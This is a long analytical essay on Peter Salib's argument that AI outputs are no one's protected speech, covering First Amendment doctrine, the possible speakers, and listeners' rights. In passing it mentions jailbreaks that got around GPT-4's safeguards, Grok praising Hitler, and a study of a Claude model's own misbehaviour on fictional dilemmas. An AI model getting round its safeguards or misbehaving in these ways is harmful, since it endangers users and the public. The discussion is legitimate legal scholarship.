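# Peter Salib's thesis that AI outputs are not protected speech

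## Why does it matter whether AI outputs are protected speech?

The First Amendment to the United States Constitution bars the government from "abridging the freedom of speech". Courts test laws that restrict speech, and many laws fail the strictest tests. Generative AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude produce text, images, sound and computer code in response to prompts. Some legislators want to restrict some of these outputs, such as instructions for making weapons. How hard such a law would be to defend in court depends largely on whether AI outputs are anyone's protected speech.

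Peter Salib's *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, published in the Washington University Law Review in 2024, argues that the First Amendment does not protect AI outputs. Salib is a law professor at the University of Houston, where he teaches First Amendment law, according to the University of Chicago Law School's profile *Peter N. Salib, ’16, Assistant Professor of Law*. He is also law and policy adviser to the Center for AI Safety, a role he discloses on the article's first page. In 2023 the San Francisco organisation published a statement, signed by leading AI researchers, that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Salib starts with the laws he thinks are necessary to avert a catastrophe, then asks whether the Constitution allows them. That order fits his advisory role, though the role is no reason to discount his legal argument.

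### What Salib claims

Salib argues that when a generative AI system produces an output, nobody who holds First Amendment rights is communicating. In his view, the output is not the protected speech of the system's creators, its corporate owner, the user who wrote the prompt, or the system itself. Several free speech scholars had attributed outputs to one or another of these speakers, and he wrote against what he called an emerging consensus. His claim covers what a system generates. He does not dispute that a person who reads an output and then chooses to publish it is speaking.

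Salib argues that if AI outputs are not protected speech, lawmakers would have "significant, but not limitless" discretion to regulate them. Courts would still review laws on AI outputs under the First Amendment, but with the weaker tests they use for restrictions on listening or on tools for speech. A wildly overbroad law that served an unimportant goal would fail even these tests. Salib predicts that most well-crafted safety laws would pass.

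The most prominent warnings about denying protection to AI outputs concern a more extreme position than Salib's. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech group, argued in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), filed in a lawsuit over a chatbot, that government would have "almost limitless power" over AI systems if their output were unprotected. That would follow if outputs fell outside the First Amendment altogether, but Salib does not claim that they do.

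Salib does not appear to have revised the thesis since. Harvard Law School's notice *“AI Outputs are Not Protected Speech” with Professor Peter Salib* (2025), for a talk that April, repeats it unchanged. In 2024 he held only that AIs have no First Amendment rights under present law, and he allowed that they might acquire some one day. His newer work does not contradict that position, though it can look like a reversal. The University of Houston's faculty page *Peter N. Salib* describes research on giving powerful AIs legal rights and duties, and a forthcoming book on AI rights. He proposes these rights as incentives for AI systems to behave well, not as protections the Constitution already provides.

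No court has decided whether AI outputs are protected speech. Lyons (2026) recounts in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* that the first court to face the question was "not prepared" to hold that a language model's output is speech, and that the case then settled. Scholars also disagree. At a Vanderbilt debate that Lensing (2026) reported in November in *Silicon Speech*, Eugene Volokh argued that regulations of AI outputs should face the same First Amendment rules as regulations of other speech.

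### How courts sort laws about speech

The test a court applies to a law that affects speech depends largely on whether the law is content-based, meaning that it singles out speech based on what is said. A law that forbids instructions for making a toxin but permits instructions for making bubble bath is content-based, because nobody can apply it without reading the instructions. The Supreme Court has also created special tests for some kinds of harmful speech, several of which depend on the speaker's state of mind.

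| What the law does | Test | What the government or plaintiff must show |
|---|---|---|
| Singles out speech by its content | Strict scrutiny | A compelling interest, and a law narrowly tailored to it |
| Burdens speech indirectly, as a noise limit does | Intermediate scrutiny | A substantial interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and no burden on speech much beyond what that interest needs |
| Punishes incitement | *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) | The speaker aimed at imminent lawless action, and the speech was likely to produce it |
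| Allows damages for false statements that injure public officials or public figures | *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) | "Actual malice": the speaker knew the statement was false, or recklessly ignored whether it was |
| Punishes threats | *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) | The speaker recklessly ignored the risk that others would take the words as a threat of violence |

Salib calls strict scrutiny a high hurdle, but a fair number of laws survive it, and he rejects its reputation for being fatal to every law as empirically false. The incitement test may be a higher hurdle. Salib gave VentureBeat the example of a person who declares that the government must be overthrown by force to bring about a dictatorship of the proletariat. The state cannot punish that person unless they are calling for lawbreaking that is both imminent and likely.

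The state-of-mind requirements give speakers some room for honest mistakes. If a newspaper had to pay for every such mistake about a senator, editors would hold back true and valuable reporting along with the false. Even private individuals who sue for defamation generally have to prove at least negligence.

Salib divides this body of law into a core of protected speech and a surrounding "penumbra", a term he borrows from the Supreme Court. The penumbra contains things that are not protected speech themselves but help people produce or receive it, such as listening, loudspeakers, television cables, and even a campsite in a public park when protesters sleep there to draw attention to homelessness. Courts apply the strictest tests to laws aimed at the core and review laws aimed at the penumbra, which burden speech only indirectly, less strictly. Salib concedes that this scheme describes only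 the main patterns and has exceptions. He prefers it to the usual distinction between content-based laws and other laws because courts sometimes review a law leniently even though its text refers to content.

He then defends the two levels of protection using the three standard theories of why free speech deserves protection: it makes democratic self-government possible, serves individual autonomy, and helps people find the truth. On each theory, he argues, a direct restriction does more damage than an indirect one because the legislature must single out an idea it dislikes, and because banning an idea leaves the speaker no other way to express it. His example is the punk band Minor Threat. A ban on punk rock would apply wherever the band played, but under a noise ordinance the band could still play in the daytime, away from houses, or with the amplifier turned down.

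This persuasively explains why noise limits get easier treatment than censorship, but it applies less well to AI. A law about AI outputs would also have to specify the content it forbids, which some free speech lawyers consider dangerous. Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center told a September briefing of the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026) that people in government will want to control what information and viewpoints AI systems give the public, and that this comes closest to the core of what the First Amendment guards against. Salib answers that a law's justification matters more than its wording, so a legislature that fears mass poisoning is not taking sides in a debate. This answer is stronger for laws about nerve agents than for laws about contested political claims.

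### Why safety laws would have to regulate outputs

Salib argues that legislatures cannot avoid much of this trouble, because they cannot make AI safe without restricting what AI systems produce. He is concerned about chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, deception, discrimination, and autonomous systems that pursue goals nobody intended, and he traces each risk to a class of outputs. The biological risk, for example, arises when a user can get genetic sequences or synthesis instructions from a model. As capable models spread, policing everyone who might misuse them becomes harder, so he would rather have models that cannot produce such material.

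Salib's reason for regulating outputs, rather than a model's code or training data, is technical. The programmers of the video game Pong chose the size of the court and the speed of the ball, and wrote rules to match. Nobody writes such rules for the answers of a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Engineers run huge amounts of text through a network, and training adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its outputs, until it produces coherent text. In this sense the model learns its own rules. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, already had more than a hundred billion parameters, and inspecting them does little to help predict what the model will do. Language models are also general. A program that labels photographs "cat" or "not cat" has two possible outputs, while a language model can respond to almost any prompt, even on subjects its makers know nothing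 about.

Salib concludes that a legislature cannot simply mandate safe code, because nobody knows how to specify it. It also cannot prescribe training data that would guarantee a safe model. It can instead let developers train a model, require tests of its outputs, and attach legal consequences to the results. If a model regularly gave highly dangerous outputs, the law could forbid its release or even require its destruction. If the failures were mild and occasional, the developer might owe damages for each one. Salib thinks damages alone would not be enough, because no company could pay for a pandemic, and a penalty larger than a company can pay deters it too little.

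The tests would also need a margin of safety. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, often by adjusting them towards answers that human raters prefer. Salib compares this to teaching values to an unruly child, because the worst outputs become rarer but remain possible. OpenAI did extensive safety work on GPT-4 before releasing it, but users soon found "jailbreaks", prompts that got around the safeguards. A model's refusal to give instructions for the nerve agent VX in a test is therefore limited evidence of what millions of users will get out of it. Salib concludes that the law should also treat less dangerous outputs, such as instructions for tear gas or rat poison, as signs of weak safeguards and respond to them.

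This was the technical picture in 2023 and 2024, when Salib wrote that no existing system was likely to cause large-scale destruction on its own and based his argument on systems soon to come. The evidence since then is mixed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory, in which help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. But in *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), Anthropic treated that newer model as having reached the lower of the company's two risk thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which covers non-novel weapons. Salib has also refined his account of the danger. In an essay listed on AI Frontiers' page *Peter N. Salib*, he writes that language models do not resemble the AIs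 of the classic arguments, which pursued arbitrary and barely comprehensible goals, but that they pose risks of their own.

### Where those laws meet the strict tests

If a court held that AI outputs are protected speech, a law against dangerous chemical instructions would face strict scrutiny because it is content-based. Preventing chemical attacks is very probably a compelling interest, and Salib thinks a law confined to the worst outputs, such as a recipe for VX, might survive.

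The margin is harder to defend. Narrow tailoring means that a law should restrict little speech beyond what its purpose requires, and a rule that also penalises instructions for rat poison deliberately restricts speech that would cause no catastrophe. Salib points to *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union* (2004), in which the Supreme Court kept a law against online material harmful to children from taking effect. The comparison is imperfect because the Court in that case could name a less restrictive alternative, software that lets parents filter what their children see. A government defending a margin around chemical weapons could reply that no less restrictive rule works, because safeguards let some dangerous outputs through. Salib claims only that such a law "might" fail, and the precedent supports little more than that. But a legislature that feared losing in court might well drop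 the margin, which on his account would remove most of the law's safety benefit.

The incitement test fits even worse. A prosecutor would have to prove that someone aimed at lawless action, but a model can produce a dangerous output against the wishes of everyone who built it, and it is unclear what it would mean for the model itself to intend harm. The harm must also be imminent, while testing before release is meant to allow action while the harm is still remote. The defamation and threat tests raise the same difficulty about state of mind. Negligence would be the easiest of these requirements to prove, though Salib doubts that regulators could readily show it in such a technical and fast-moving field. In an abstract featured in Legal Theory Blog's *Norton on Nonhuman Speakers and the Constitution* (2026), Helen Norton of the University of Colorado starts by assuming that AI outputs are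 speech with no identifiable human speaker, and likewise notes that the law sometimes requires proof of a speaker's culpable state of mind.

Salib told VentureBeat that protected status would be "quite dire for our ability to regulate these systems". Lyons (2026), in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability*, argues that many outputs are protected speech but that courts and regulators would still have meaningful tools, because a law may punish content that the First Amendment does not cover. He gives the example of a chatbot that produces demonstrably false statements. For harms of that kind, where a court can examine a particular output and the injury it caused, protected status may matter less than Salib suggests. Salib's argument is strongest for a rule that would keep a model off the market because of what it produced in a test, before anyone has been hurt.

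## Why does Salib say that AI outputs are no one's protected speech?

Salib considers each person or entity that might claim an AI output as its own speech, and gives a reason to reject each claim. He can leave open whether outputs are speech at all, because he needs to show only that they are not the speech of anyone with First Amendment rights. Courts already ask whose speech a law restricts. For example, they distinguish a cable company's own messages from the channels it has to carry, and a mall owner's speech from that of people who hand out leaflets in the mall.

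### The makers

Much of the debate has been about whether outputs are the speech of the people who make the system. In 2011 the Supreme Court held that video games qualify for First Amendment protection because they communicate ideas, as books and films do. Two years later the legal scholar Stuart Minor Benjamin proposed a test under which other software's output is its creator's speech if it transmits a substantive message from the creator to an audience. Benjamin thought that search results passed, because programmers build in their judgment of which websites are worth reading. Tim Wu replied that programmers mostly want a search engine to perform a task rather than communicate a message. In 2019 Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo extended Benjamin's view to social media bots, and wrote that a greater distance between a creator and a bot's output should not reduce protection. Volokh, Mark Lemley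 and Peter Henderson suggested in 2023 that generative AI outputs are often their creators' speech too.

Salib accepts that software can convey its maker's message. His example is *Papers, Please*, a video game in which the player checks passports for a totalitarian state. Its creator wanted to say something about the banality of evil, so although he could let the program generate some encounters at random, he had to keep them consistent with that idea. If the random encounters had portrayed totalitarian rule as humane and wise, and he had made no effort to prevent this, it would be hard to call the game his comment on totalitarianism.

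Salib argues that the makers of a large language model do the opposite, because they want a system that can produce text on almost anything. GPT-4 can describe the mating behaviour of the western corn rootworm, though OpenAI's engineers very probably have no message about it. Claude once told Salib that its favourite Beatle was Paul. Even if everyone at Anthropic preferred George, nobody there would treat the answer as a malfunction. When an output does match its makers' opinion, Salib attributes this to chance, as when a stopped watch shows the right time.

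He adds that a maker who wanted to communicate through a language model would find it very hard. A model needs a huge amount of text before it can write coherently (for GPT-3, the equivalent of several hundred billion words), and training on that text leaves it able to write about nearly everything. Developers can then adjust it towards answers that human raters prefer, or fine-tune it by training it further on a small set of chosen examples. But these methods instil general values, knowledge or style. A model trained to reflect Buddhist values would still write about the weather and the history of the Yucatán, mostly in ways its maker had never considered.

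Here Salib returns to his comparison of training an AI with raising a child. A mother teaches her daughter to be kind, and the girl says she loves Aunt Jennifer. The girl says this partly because of how her mother raised her, but nobody takes it as the mother's message, and the mother may dislike Aunt Jennifer. Salib also imagines a state law that requires businesses to serve customers regardless of their sexual identity. A web designer makes a wedding site for a gay couple, despite the religious views her parents taught her, because she thinks such laws should outweigh private disagreements. Her parents could not challenge the law by claiming that her work was their speech.

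The comparison with a parent and child shows that influencing a speaker is not the same as speaking, but it is less helpful for deciding how the law should treat AI. Children in the United States have First Amendment rights, so a child's words are still protected when a court refuses to treat them as the parent's. AI companies also sell their models' answers to the public under a brand name, which parents do not do with their children's answers.

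### Editors, parades and algorithms

Volokh (2024), in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, answers Salib by name with a different comparison, between AI companies and newspaper publishers. A publisher hires reporters and sets an editorial direction without dictating each article. AI companies choose training data, fine-tune their models and build in safeguards, partly according to their own preferences and ideologies. Volokh thinks this gives them a claim to the same rights as publishers. He concedes that the companies neither intend nor foresee some outputs, and he rests the case for protection more on users than on companies.

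The Supreme Court has protected editorial choices that together convey no particular message. In *Hurley* (1995), it let the organisers of a St Patrick's Day parade in Boston exclude a gay and lesbian group, although they admitted almost everyone else and the parade's themes conflicted. The Court wrote that a "narrow, succinctly articulable message is not a condition of constitutional protection". It relied on this passage in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a challenge to Florida and Texas laws limiting how social media platforms moderate posts. The Court sent both cases back to the lower courts, but the majority said that Facebook and YouTube engage in expression when they write standards for their main feeds and use algorithms to apply them.

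Salib drafted this part of his article while *Moody* was pending, and one of his examples now looks weak. He writes that a bot that reposts everything except praise for Joe Biden does not communicate its maker's message, because any such message is lost among all the other posts. The *Moody* majority, however, reasoned that a newspaper could grant every candidate but one a right of reply and keep its protection, and that such a focused choice is especially expressive. On that reasoning, a developer that trains a model to avoid a handful of opinions has made an editorial choice, however broad the model's other outputs are.

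The parade's organisers and the platforms, however, selected from what other people had already chosen to say, while an AI company sets conditions for text that nobody has yet written. They also wanted to leave messages out, whereas a law against nerve agent recipes would require developers to exclude material that most large ones already try to exclude. Such a law would mainly override the editorial choices of developers who, as Volokh notes, advertise "uncensored" models.

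Four justices in *Moody* doubted that every automated decision deserves the same protection. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, wrote separately that the First Amendment protects people who decide to remove certain posts and build an algorithm to find them, even if the algorithm does most of the deleting. But she suggested that if a platform's owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and a large language model determines what counts as hateful, technology may weaken the connection to a human being's right to decide which ideas deserve expression. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch, observed that even the people who build AI algorithms do not really understand their decisions, and asked whether such decisions are "equally expressive as the decisions made by humans."

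These passages help Salib because they treat human choice as something a court must find rather than assume. But they are questions, and they concern removing posts. Volokh accepts that similar arguments can be made about generated text. In *Barrett's Moody Concurrence*, an episode of the advocacy group TechFreedom's podcast, Barthold calls Barrett's opinion "wholly wrong" and argues that the First Amendment protects algorithms and AI.

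### Does training on written values change the answer?

The *Moody* majority did not address feeds whose algorithms respond only to what users do and not to the platform's own content standards. A language model responds to what users ask, but its maker may also have trained it on written standards. Anthropic, for example, has published a document it calls a constitution, which describes how its Claude models should act and why. Such a document resembles Facebook's community standards more closely than anything in Salib's account of training does.

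How far the standards explain a given output is partly an empirical question. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues reported experiments on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut the model's own misbehaviour to about zero on one test of fictional dilemmas, and training on documents about the constitution also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test raised the test score but did not improve results in separate audits. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

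The results of Kutasov and colleagues count against any claim that makers can shape only superficial features of a model's output. Lindsey's assessment makes it harder to presume that a particular output reflects its maker's values. Neither defeats Salib's comparison with the child, because that comparison assumes that the upbringing worked. The stronger legal objection is that a company that writes standards, trains a model to follow them and sells the result is doing what the platforms did in *Moody*.

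Elon Musk's company xAI makes a version of this objection in court in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which challenges a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems. xAI says the law would force it to redesign its model, Grok. It describes the selection of example answers for fine-tuning as "an intensely editorial undertaking". It imagines a developer in Oklahoma City who dislikes the Denver Nuggets and trains a model to name Oklahoma City's Shai Gilgeous-Alexander, not Denver's Nikola Jokić, as the best basketball player. It also quotes Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each query, under which Grok should not avoid politically incorrect claims if they are well substantiated.

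The basketball example exposes a weakness in Salib's technical argument. He shows that no maker could get everything a model produces to convey one message, but a maker can push the model towards a particular answer on a chosen subject. xAI also gives a real example, the Chinese model DeepSeek, which either refuses questions about Taiwan and the Tiananmen Square massacre or gives the Chinese government's position. It would be odd to attribute those responses to chance, like the time on a stopped watch.

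Other parts of the complaint support Salib. xAI calls Grok a general-purpose model and says that language models learn patterns without rules that humans define. Salib could also grant that xAI's decisions are expressive, because he distinguishes the act of training a model, which might sometimes be speech, from the model's outputs. The two are hard to separate, though, because a developer whose model fails a test of its outputs has to change the training or the safeguards, so a law about outputs also influences those decisions. Salib's premise is weakest where the decisions express a political outlook, as xAI says its own do, and much stronger where the output is a recipe that the developer was trying to suppress.

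AI companies have been inconsistent about whose speech their models' outputs are. Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025), in *Intentionally Unintentional*, wrote that no large developer had claimed its models' outputs as its own speech, and pointed to Google's notice that Gemini's suggestions do not represent Google's views. xAI has since made such a claim. Stanger and Schneier (2026), in *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not*, recall that when Grok praised Hitler in 2025, xAI blamed a code update independent of the model. They object that companies call outputs speech when a state regulates them and disown the same outputs when they cause harm. This damages the companies' credibility more than their legal position, since a newspaper can disclaim a columnist's views and still have a right to print the column.

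### The user

Cass Sunstein, a law professor at Harvard, has argued that AI is the user's instrument. If the government forbids certain responses to a prompt, he wrote, it is regulating a person, and it does not matter that AI generated the text.

Salib compares prompting an AI to asking a friend for a poem. In his example, Amber challenges Betty to write a haiku about fettuccine alfredo, and Betty's poem mentions cream, which the traditional recipe does not contain. If the poem were Amber's speech, the mistake would be hers, but it is clearly Betty's. A more detailed request would not make the poem Amber's either, because she could ask for something "evocative, sensuous" and still receive lines that she disagrees with or finds dull. Salib actually got the poem from GPT-4, and he thinks the same reasoning shows that it is not his speech.

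Salib contrasts generative AI with Twitter, where software processes, ranks and displays a message but the user supplies the words. With generative AI, the software supplies most of the content and the user can only nudge it. Salib notes that the United States Copyright Office used almost identical reasoning in 2023 when it considered whether users can copyright AI-generated works. He allows a narrow exception for a user who tells a model to repeat a text word for word. A safety law could exempt such repetition with little loss of safety, since the user already has the text.

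This step is persuasive for a short request, where the user is plainly waiting to find out the answer, but less so for someone who spends an afternoon directing a draft line by line. Salib replies that even careful prompting narrows the possible outputs only modestly, a claim that becomes less convincing as models follow instructions more closely. Volokh's defence of users as speakers does not contradict Salib on who is speaking. Volokh compares AI to a camera or voice recorder, which courts protect because people use recordings in later speech, and he grants that a person making a recording is not yet speaking. His argument supports protecting AI as a tool, which Salib accepts in a weaker form.

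### The AI itself

If an AI's outputs are not its maker's or its user's speech, they might be the AI's. Toni Massaro and Helen Norton argued in 2016 that existing law presents few barriers to First Amendment coverage for a sufficiently sophisticated AI. Such a system could supply information, help people find the truth and contribute to democratic culture. If it became advanced enough, its autonomy might also matter morally.

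Salib agrees that AI systems can serve many of the purposes of free speech, but argues that a speaker can serve all of them and still lack the right. He gives the example of Belgians in Belgium, since the Supreme Court has held that foreign citizens outside the United States have no rights under the US Constitution. He thinks this makes some sense, because speakers can also use speech to defraud, threaten and conspire, and a state that grants free speech needs to be able to enforce the duties that go with it.

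A Belgian visiting Chicago does have First Amendment rights, however, so the comparison alone does not exclude a model running on a computer in Texas. Salib answers that a model's location matters little when anyone who has its parameters can copy them to a server abroad. His stronger argument is that American courts have not extended constitutional rights to anything non-human, apart from the special case of corporations. In 1983, for example, a federal appeals court held that a talking cat was not a "person" under the Bill of Rights.

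Salib warns that extending rights to AI would raise problems that no earlier extension of rights has raised. He asks whether each copy of an AI would have a vote if AI gained the right to vote along with free speech, and whether one copy could bring a claim that another had already lost in court. This is the least disputed of his four steps. Volokh also says that current AI programs have no constitutional rights, and adds that they appear to have no self to express.

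### The company that owns the model

Corporations have First Amendment rights even though they are not human. Benjamin Wittes wrote in Lawfare in 2023 that he saw no difference, for First Amendment purposes, between OpenAI's interest in ChatGPT's outputs and the New York Times's interest in its articles. Sunstein took a similar view.

Salib replies that a company has speech rights only so that people do not lose theirs by acting through it. Suppose a group of Alabama pastors write an appeal for civil rights and form a newspaper company to print it. If a court could seize the company's presses without hearing a free speech defence, it would silence the pastors. The Supreme Court reasoned this way in *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), describing a corporation as an association of citizens. It held in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2020) that an American organisation's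 foreign affiliates had no First Amendment rights, because they were foreign organisations operating abroad. Salib concludes that a company can claim no more speech protection than its human members could. The justices who disagreed with *Citizens United* wanted companies to have fewer speech rights than people.

Barrett gave much the same account of corporate rights in *Moody*, so the principle seems secure. But it can defeat a company's claim only if the maker step has already succeeded. If the employees who write a model's standards are making expressive choices, the company can assert their rights. The *Moody* majority also attributed content standards to the platforms themselves, without looking for an employee who held each view, and OpenAI or xAI could ask for the same treatment.

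### Other arguments that outputs are not speech

Several writers reach a similar conclusion by arguing that AI outputs are not speech at all. They go further than Salib, who accepts that readers have a limited right to receive outputs even if nobody with First Amendment rights produced them.

Salib thinks AI outputs can contain ideas and views. Karl Manheim and Jeffery Atik argue that they contain none, because an output merely resembles the training data statistically. Salib replies that protesters who chant a familiar slogan are certainly speaking, even though they add nothing creative. Language models also solve problems that were not in their training data, which a system that only recombined old text could not do. If Manheim and Atik mean that models are not conscious, Salib doubts that anyone can be sure of that. He thinks it is enough for legal purposes that people can learn from an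 output or argue with it, as they would with a foreign professor's lecture.

Atkinson and colleagues base their argument on intention. If someone accidentally spills paint on a sheet of paper, a police officer can throw the paper away without raising a free speech issue, but a portrait is different because a person meant to convey something. In their view, intention requires sentience and self-awareness, which models lack, and developers intend no particular output. They infer that users have little or no First Amendment right to receive what a model produces. Their theory has the same weakness as Salib's, because they allow that protection becomes more likely the more a developer directs a model towards particular outputs. It also relies on a claim about machine minds that Salib doesn't need. Their fallback argument, that the First Amendment has only ever recognised human speech, would be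 enough to exclude the AI as a speaker without that claim.

Mackenzie Austin and Max Levy propose a test they call speech certainty. As Navaroli (2026) explains in *Does AI Have Speech Rights?*, words count as speech under this test only if the speaker knows their content when speaking. Chatbots fail the test, as does every other system trained by gradient descent, the method by which most modern AI adjusts its parameters. The test is simple, but spam filters would also fail it, and perhaps so would the software that platforms use to moderate posts. Barrett would protect people who decide what to remove and leave most of the deleting to an algorithm, even though they do not know about each deletion when it happens. Salib's approach is easier to reconcile with *Moody* because he asks whether a person is trying to communicate, not whether that person knows every word in advance.

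Mwafulirwa (2026), in *A Free Speech Dilemma*, argues that AI outputs should be protected because they derive from human expression. Squeezing an orange changes its form, but the juice is still orange. On this view, current chatbots similarly extend human expression into a new medium, because they learn from human writing and operate within limits that people set. Outputs would lose protection if that link broke, for instance after repeated training on AI-generated data. Courts would consider evidence such as how much of the training data people wrote and whether prompts meaningfully shape the results. The link to human writing explains why outputs resemble speech so closely, but not who is speaking. The people whose writing went into the training data did not choose to tell a particular user anything, just as the writers a novelist learned from are not the speakers of her novels.

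## What protection is left for people who read AI outputs or write with them?

Even if nobody with First Amendment rights speaks through an AI output, people still read it and use it in their own writing. Salib thinks the First Amendment protects both activities, though less strongly than it protects speaking. His critics think these uses are enough to justify full protection. Volokh, Lemley and Henderson suggested in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that courts may not need to decide whether outputs are their makers' speech, because users' rights may determine whether the outputs are protected.

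### Hearing a speaker who has no rights

In his first model, Salib compares an AI output to the speech of a foreigner abroad, who has no First Amendment rights but whom Americans may want to hear. He complains that scholars often invoke listeners' rights without asking how strong those rights are when the speaker has none. When the speaker does have rights, courts protect listening strongly, because a right to speak would mean little if the government could stop every willing listener from hearing the speech. So he looks for cases in which only the listener had rights.

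Salib's main example is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972). Stanford graduate students had invited Ernest Mandel, a Belgian journalist and Marxist, to a conference in 1969. A statute barred foreigners who advocated the doctrines of "world communism" from entering the country, and the Attorney General refused to waive the bar for Mandel. American professors who wanted to debate with him sued. The Court agreed that the case involved their First Amendment rights, but it ruled for the government. Salib notes that the statute singled out a political viewpoint, so it would probably have been struck down if Mandel himself had had First Amendment rights as a speaker.

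Salib finds the same pattern in *Pell v. Procunier* (1974). California let prison officials refuse journalists face-to-face interviews with particular prisoners, because press attention had given some prisoners influence that led to disciplinary problems. The Court held that the prisoners had no right to speak to the press this way. On Salib's reading, that left only the journalists' interest in listening, and the Court upheld the rule because the state had a substantial reason for it. The Court did not require a compelling interest or narrow tailoring.

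Under the test Salib derives from these cases, the government may restrict AI outputs if it has a legitimate reason that is not a pretext. This test is easier to pass than intermediate scrutiny because the government would not have to show that the law closely fits its purpose.

### How much can *Kleindienst* support?

Sunstein (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, argues that the Court decided *Kleindienst* on the basis of the government's power to keep foreigners out. He thinks the case matters for AI because the Court recognised listeners' rights even though the speaker had none. He infers that any restriction on such speech needs an adequate justification, and that a law forbidding AI to criticise the president would be unconstitutional. He would say the same of a law requiring the Magic Eight Ball, a toy that gives stock answers to questions, to give favourable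 answers about the president. Even so, he considers it an open question whether the First Amendment protects people who want to read something from an AI.

Salib replies with *Bridges v. Wixon* (1945), another immigration case about communist literature. The union organiser whom the government wanted to deport was already living in the United States, so he had First Amendment rights. The Court held that the government could not deport him without proving that he advocated its violent overthrow. Salib argues that if the immigration setting explained the lenient review in *Kleindienst*, review in *Bridges* should have been lenient too. But the speaker's rights were not the only difference between the cases, since the government was deporting a resident in *Bridges* and refusing entry to a visitor in *Kleindienst*. Salib acknowledges that *Bridges* was formally a decision about a statute, which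 the Court interpreted to avoid a constitutional problem.

The *Kleindienst* opinion itself supports Sunstein. The Court applied the phrase "facially legitimate and bona fide" to the Attorney General's reason for refusing Mandel a waiver, which was that Mandel had gone beyond the stated purposes of an earlier visit. It did not use the phrase to judge the ban on communists, because the professors had conceded that Congress could exclude all such foreigners whatever the First Amendment interests of Americans. The Court relied on Congress's "plenary" power over immigration and said that courts would not weigh such a reason against listeners' interests. It added that Mandel's books and telephone speeches might have mattered if it had needed to balance First Amendment rights against regulatory interests, which suggests that such balancing might be appropriate where no immigration power is involved.

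*Kleindienst* is therefore weak support for a general rule that any honest and legitimate reason is enough. *Pell* is better support because it does not involve borders, but prison officials, too, have unusual authority over the people they oversee. Salib notes that prisoners kept the right to send uncensored letters, so journalists could still learn their views. Together, the cases support only the narrower claim that restrictions on listening do not always face strict scrutiny. Salib concedes that Sunstein's reading is most plausible for laws that single out a viewpoint, but *Pell* did not involve such a law.

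### Do listeners justify full protection?

Volokh would apply ordinary First Amendment rules to AI outputs even if nobody is speaking. He points out that the Amendment protects "speech", not just speakers, and that democracy and the search for truth depend on people who weigh ideas as well as people who produce them. Courts have protected foreign propaganda and commercial advertising largely for the sake of the audience. Readers also have a protected interest in reading Aristotle and Machiavelli, even though dead authors have no constitutional rights.

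The Aristotle example is weaker than it seems, because readers usually get a dead author's work from a living publisher or bookseller, who does have rights. Salib answers the advertising example similarly, by noting that advertisements can express the advertiser's own political views. The foreign propaganda example is harder for him to answer. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office held back communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee returned a card asking for it. Corliss Lamont, who wanted an issue of *Peking Review*, won even though its publisher in China had no rights under Salib's own account of foreigners' rights.

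In a footnote, Salib reads *Lamont* as a case about privacy and compelled speech, because the card forced political dissidents to identify themselves to the government. The card did have that effect, but Salib's leading case, *Kleindienst*, contradicts his narrow reading. The justices who decided it listed *Lamont* among their decisions on the right to receive information, and described the law in that case as an unjustifiable burden on the addressee's own First Amendment right. Still, *Lamont* does not establish that every restriction on listening faces strict scrutiny, and it concerned political ideas, where listeners have their strongest claim.

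In *AI + 1A*, a paper for TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) counts *Lamont* among eight Supreme Court decisions from 1943 to 2017 that support a right to receive information. He leaves out *Kleindienst*, which he calls "a wash". In most of the eight, someone with First Amendment rights also wanted to speak or publish, so those cases do not isolate the listener's right the way *Lamont* does.

Barthold uses *Smith v. California* (1959) to answer the suggestion that readers have a right only to whatever is left after the government has regulated AI at the source. A Los Angeles ordinance punished booksellers for stocking obscene books even if they did not know what was in them. The Supreme Court struck it down because cautious booksellers would stock fewer lawful books, and the public would lose access to them. AI companies that faced liability for bad outputs might likewise make their models refuse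 harmless questions. But the Court was protecting access to books that already had constitutional protection, and Salib disputes that AI outputs have it.

Other writers would give readers less protection than Salib does. Kate Crawford, a professor at the University of Southern California, argues in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that the right-to-listen cases all involved human speakers. She cites a court that found no right to listen to captive macaques, and *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), in which the Supreme Court rejected a general right to sue over the censorship of other people's posts. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) adds that a falling tree does not become a speaker because somebody hears it. Salib's position is easier to defend, because a chatbot, unlike a tree, can give its reader a hypothesis or a political argument to consider.

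*Murthy* limits who may sue, but it would not stop a reader who could show an interest in particular outputs. Companies may also be able to sue on behalf of their users. Branum (2026), in *If AI Outputs Aren't Speech, Who Has to Prove They're Human?*, points out that the judge who was "not prepared" to call a chatbot's output speech still let Character Technologies, the chatbot's maker, assert its users' right to receive that output.

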